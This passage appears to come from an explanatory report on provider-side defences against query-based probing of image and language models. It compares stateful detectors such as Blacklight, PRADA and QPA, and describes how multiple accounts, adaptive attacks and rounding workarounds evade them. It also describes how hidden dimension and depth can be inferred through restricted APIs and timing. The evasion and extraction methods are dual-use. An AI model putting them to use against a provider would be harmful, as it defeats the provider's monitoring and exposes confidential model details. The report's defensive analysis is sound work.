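4. It keeps the 50 highest hashes as the image's fingerprint.
5. It compares the fingerprint with those of earlier queries and flags the new image if more than 25 hashes match any one of them.

A small change to an image leaves most of its fingerprint intact. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values and 3,053 runs of 20 consecutive values. Changing one value affects at most 20 of those runs, so on average it changes fewer than one of the fingerprint's 50 hashes. The provider can refuse flagged queries. It clears the stored fingerprints every day or so to save space.

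*PRADA* (2018) describes a detector for attempts to copy a model. For each customer, the detector measures the distance from each new image to the customer's closest earlier image that received the same label. With ordinary images, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Attackers who generate images in steps of a fixed size produce distances that bunch around a few values. The detector starts testing whether the distances fit a bell curve once a customer has sent about 100 queries.

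*Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer system, QPA, that analyses whole groups of queries. QPA links each new image to the most similar earlier one if the two are similar enough. It then adds up the similarities in each connected group and picks out groups with unusually high totals. A small neural network, trained on examples of attacks and innocent traffic, selects which of these groups to flag. Two innocent images that happen to look alike add little to a total, but an attack keeps adding to it.

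### Detection rates and adaptive attackers

In its developers' tests, Blacklight detected every run of five attacks on four classifiers. It usually needed two to seven queries, though the Boundary attack, a slow method, took up to 48 on average. When Blacklight refused the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. It flagged less than 0.1% of innocent images.

PRADA's results were less consistent. On a classifier of handwritten digits, it detected two copying attacks within 140 queries and a third after 5,560, without any false alarms. On a traffic-sign classifier, the setting that avoided false alarms missed one of four attacks. A stricter setting caught all four but raised many false alarms when the researchers sent series of photographs taken while approaching a sign, as a self-driving car might. *D-ADD* (2025) also describes PRADA as unsuitable for several other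 copying methods, including one that queries the model with images from a different dataset.

Li, Zhang and colleagues compared QPA with Blacklight and a similar detector called PIHA. On average, QPA flagged 96% of attack queries and 0.04% of benign ones, and it detected an attack after about 20 queries. On ImageNet, it flagged 99% of the queries in the Boundary attack, while Blacklight flagged 3%.

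Blacklight's developers had reported a 95% detection rate for the same attack and dataset. The gap may be due to the attack's goal, which was a particular wrong label in the earlier tests and any wrong label in the later ones. A provider therefore can't assume that a published detection rate will hold for a different version of the same attack, let alone for a counting probe.

Detectors perform worse when attackers adapt to them. Blacklight's developers tried several countermeasures, including adding noise to the queries, and Blacklight still detected every noisy attack that succeeded. But in later tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues, an adaptive method called OARS succeeded 78% of the time against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA. QPA cut OARS's success rate to 4%. This is encouraging, but OARS is older than QPA, so its designers could not have tailored it to QPA's use of groups.

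A detector that attackers can evade may still raise their costs. *PRADA* estimates that avoiding detection would add at least three to ten times the number of queries in the original attack. For the smaller grid sweep, that would bring the total to between 32,000 and 88,000 queries, costing $40 to $550. This would inconvenience a company or research group but probably wouldn't stop it.

### Would a detector notice a grid-counting sweep?

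Nobody appears to have tested any of these detectors on a grid-counting sweep. The images vary in both colour and size, so they don't form a series of small changes. However, the grids share a simple structure, and Blacklight's design suggests it would detect this.

Suppose the provider fingerprints plain grids as they arrive by hashing runs of 50 values, and counts repeated hashes only once. Each pixel has three colour values, so a run covers about 17 pixels. If the cells are wider than that, no run can contain more than one change of colour. Enlarging the cells further repeats the same runs more often but creates no new ones.

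If the investigator also reused the same 200 colour patterns at every cell size, a pattern drawn with 28-pixel cells would have exactly the same fingerprint as it would with 56-pixel cells. With about 40 cell sizes, some 7,800 of the 8,000 images would completely match an earlier one. Grids with new random patterns would also share many runs, because eight colours allow only 56 changes from one colour to another, and each grid has 30 places where neighbouring cells in a row meet. As the stored fingerprints accumulated, many of these grids would probably match one of them closely enough for Blacklight to flag them.

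Splitting the sweep among several accounts wouldn't evade Blacklight, which compares each image with those of all users. PRADA checks each customer separately, so attackers can defeat it by using enough accounts, as the *PRADA* paper acknowledges. It could also miss a sweep from a single account, because distances between randomly coloured grids of one size should roughly follow a bell curve, as PRADA expects of innocent traffic. PRADA's developers used images of random pixels as examples of such traffic. The 49-query classifier test would usually be over before PRADA began checking.

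QPA's response is harder to predict. It would probably link the grids into one large group with a high total similarity. But its neural network was trained on attacks that move step by step towards a classifier's boundary. A sweep has no such progression, so the network might classify the group as coincidental.

Blacklight is difficult to use this way mainly because many innocent images also contain flat colours and repeated layouts. Screenshots, charts, slides and scanned forms could match one another. Its developers had to lengthen the runs for handwritten digits because those images have large black backgrounds. Their false-alarm tests used digits, traffic signs and photographs, but not screenshots or documents.

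People also send chat models the same image more than once. They may be retrying after a connection error or asking a second question about it, and the second copy would match the first on all 50 hashes. The provider could exempt exact copies, but two screenshots of the same web page with the cursor in different places would still match.

None of these detectors examines the text of the question, although a sweep repeats the same question thousands of times. Repetition alone is a poor warning sign, because a company that extracts totals from invoices also uses one prompt for thousands of images. Checking the prompt and the image together would work better. A simple program could recognise pictures made only of equal squares in a few flat colours, and few customers would send thousands of these and ask for the size of the grid.

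A specialised filter would need little compute and would probably raise few false alarms, but it would catch only this probe and miss the altered photographs that Sitawarin and colleagues use. It might also block researchers who measure how well models read grids, as Zhang and colleagues do with Grid2Matrix.

### False alarms at scale

Even a very accurate detector produces many false alarms on a large service. Suppose a provider receives 10 million innocent image requests a day. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would flag 10,000 of them, and one with QPA's average rate of 0.04% would flag 4,000.

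If someone runs the smaller sweep on the same day, and a detector with the 0.1% false-positive rate catches 96% of the sweep's requests, there are 7,680 correct flags alongside the 10,000 false ones. That makes 57% of the flags false, compared with 100% on a day without a sweep.

Grouping the flags by account would make a sweep from one account easy to spot, since that account would have 7,680 flags. If the sweep were spread across 200 accounts, each would have about 38, while an innocent company that sends 100,000 images a day would have about 100. The share of an account's queries that the detector flags is a better guide, since it would be 96% for the sweep and 0.1% for the company. However, a casual user who uploads five versions of the same screenshot could also have a high share.

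The false-alarm rate may also rise with the size of the service, because each new image is compared with more stored images. Suppose a detector has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% when it compares each image with 10,000 others. If every comparison carries the same independent risk, comparing an image with 10 million others would produce at least one false match about 63% of the time. This estimate is crude, since matches between real images tend to cluster, but it shows why a rate from a small test set can't simply be applied to a large service.

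Providers can reduce false alarms by requiring a closer match, but they will then miss more attacks. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) analyses this trade-off formally and finds that it depends on what attackers and ordinary users send and on which image features the detector compares. When Blacklight's developers lowered its threshold from 25 matching hashes to 15, detection of one attack with larger image changes rose from 75% to 100%, but the false-alarm rate reached 0.74%. At 10 million requests a day, that would be 74,000 false alarms.

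The harm from a false alarm depends on what the provider does next. Banning the account would punish an innocent customer severely, so Li, Shan and colleagues prefer to refuse individual queries. They also consider giving suspected attackers misleading answers, as *PRADA* does. Wrong counts could hide the valleys in a sweep, but at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the provider would also give innocent users 10,000 wrong answers a day, which they would have no reason to distrust.

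### Returning less information

The closest real example of restricted outputs comes from text models. Before choosing each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model represents its current state as a list of numbers. The length of that list is the hidden dimension (*d*), which providers often keep secret because it indicates the model's size.

In 2024, teams led by Nicholas Carlini and Matthew Finlayson showed that outsiders could recover the hidden dimension through a commercial interface. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, summarise how this worked. The model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary by multiplying its state **h** by a fixed table of weights **W**:

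**z** = **Wh**

The list of scores **z** can have tens of thousands of entries, but it depends on only *d* numbers. If *d* were 2, at least one of any three such lists would be a combination of the other two. An outsider who collects score lists from many prompts can therefore find *d* by counting how many of them are linearly independent.

The 2024 attacks relied on two interface features. One returned the probabilities of likely tokens, and the other, logit bias, let developers make chosen tokens more or less likely. Together they allowed an outsider to reconstruct the full list of token scores. Most commercial providers have since restricted both features, and Ellis and colleagues suggest this was a response to the attacks.

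The paper's own two-stage method, NightVision, works under tighter restrictions. It assumes that the interface returns only the probability of the token the model produces, and that the outsider can measure how long the response takes.

The first stage estimates the hidden dimension. The researchers send prompts made of unusual character sequences, which leave the model very uncertain about the next token. They repeat each prompt up to a million times so that many different tokens appear. They then keep the tokens that appear for a large set of prompts, arrange their probabilities in a table and estimate how many independent dimensions it has.

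The second stage estimates the number of layers (*L*) from response times. For a long prompt of ℓ tokens, the time is roughly

*T* ≈ β*L*ℓ²*d* + α.

The researchers find α and β by timing open models of known size. They can then calculate *L* from the measured time and the estimate of *d*, and use *d* and *L* to estimate the total parameter count.

The researchers tested NightVision on 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters. Its estimates of the hidden dimension were off by 23% on average, but were exactly right for four models and within 10% for 12. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, its estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 53% on average, even when the researchers supplied the true hidden dimension. They didn't test any commercial service, where unfamiliar hardware and software could distort the timing.

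Restricting the outputs didn't stop the leak, but it made the attack less accurate and much more expensive. NightVision used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 method to estimate the hidden dimension to within 30%. It typically needed about 400 billion tokens per model, roughly 40,000 times as many as a full grid-counting sweep. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost about $400,000.

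Query limits become useful against the largest version of the attack, which sends 20,000 prompts a million times each, or 20 billion queries. Even with a generous limit of a million queries a day, one account would need about 55 years to send them.

The same combination wouldn't work against the grid-counting probe, which needs only the model's answers. A provider can't withhold those without making the service less useful.

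Providers have more freedom to restrict token counts, which can reveal patch sizes in far fewer queries. But rounding the counts might not hide the patch size. If Anthropic rounded every count for Claude up to the next 500, most of the jumps at multiples of 28 pixels would disappear. Between 800 and 1,092 pixels, the count would change only after 868 and 1,064. The largest whole number that divides both is still 28.

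Removing token counts would make it hard for customers to check their bills, and response times might still reveal some of the same jumps, because an image with more tokens should take longer to process. However, Ellis and colleagues timed only text prompts, and the timing differences for images may be too small to measure over an ordinary internet connection.

### Checking who holds an account

Identity checks address the other controls' main weakness, that one person can open many accounts. The Blacklight and QPA papers both assume that attackers can do this, and Li, Zhang and colleagues treat the cost of switching accounts as negligible. A provider can raise that cost by verifying its customers. If an investigator paid $20 for each verified account, the 200 accounts in the earlier example would cost $4,000, far more than the queries.

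Account verification hinders a sweep only if the provider also sets a low query limit for each account. Otherwise, the investigator can run the whole sweep from one verified account. Business customers need high limits for legitimate work, so any of them could send 8,000 grids without exceeding their normal volume. With verification, the provider would at least know whom to contact afterwards, if it noticed the sweep.

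If every account with enough capacity for a sweep had to carry a verified name, independent auditors would also find it harder to check whether a provider was giving everyone the same image pipeline. An auditor may want to test a service without the provider's knowledge, because a provider that recognises the account could treat its queries differently.
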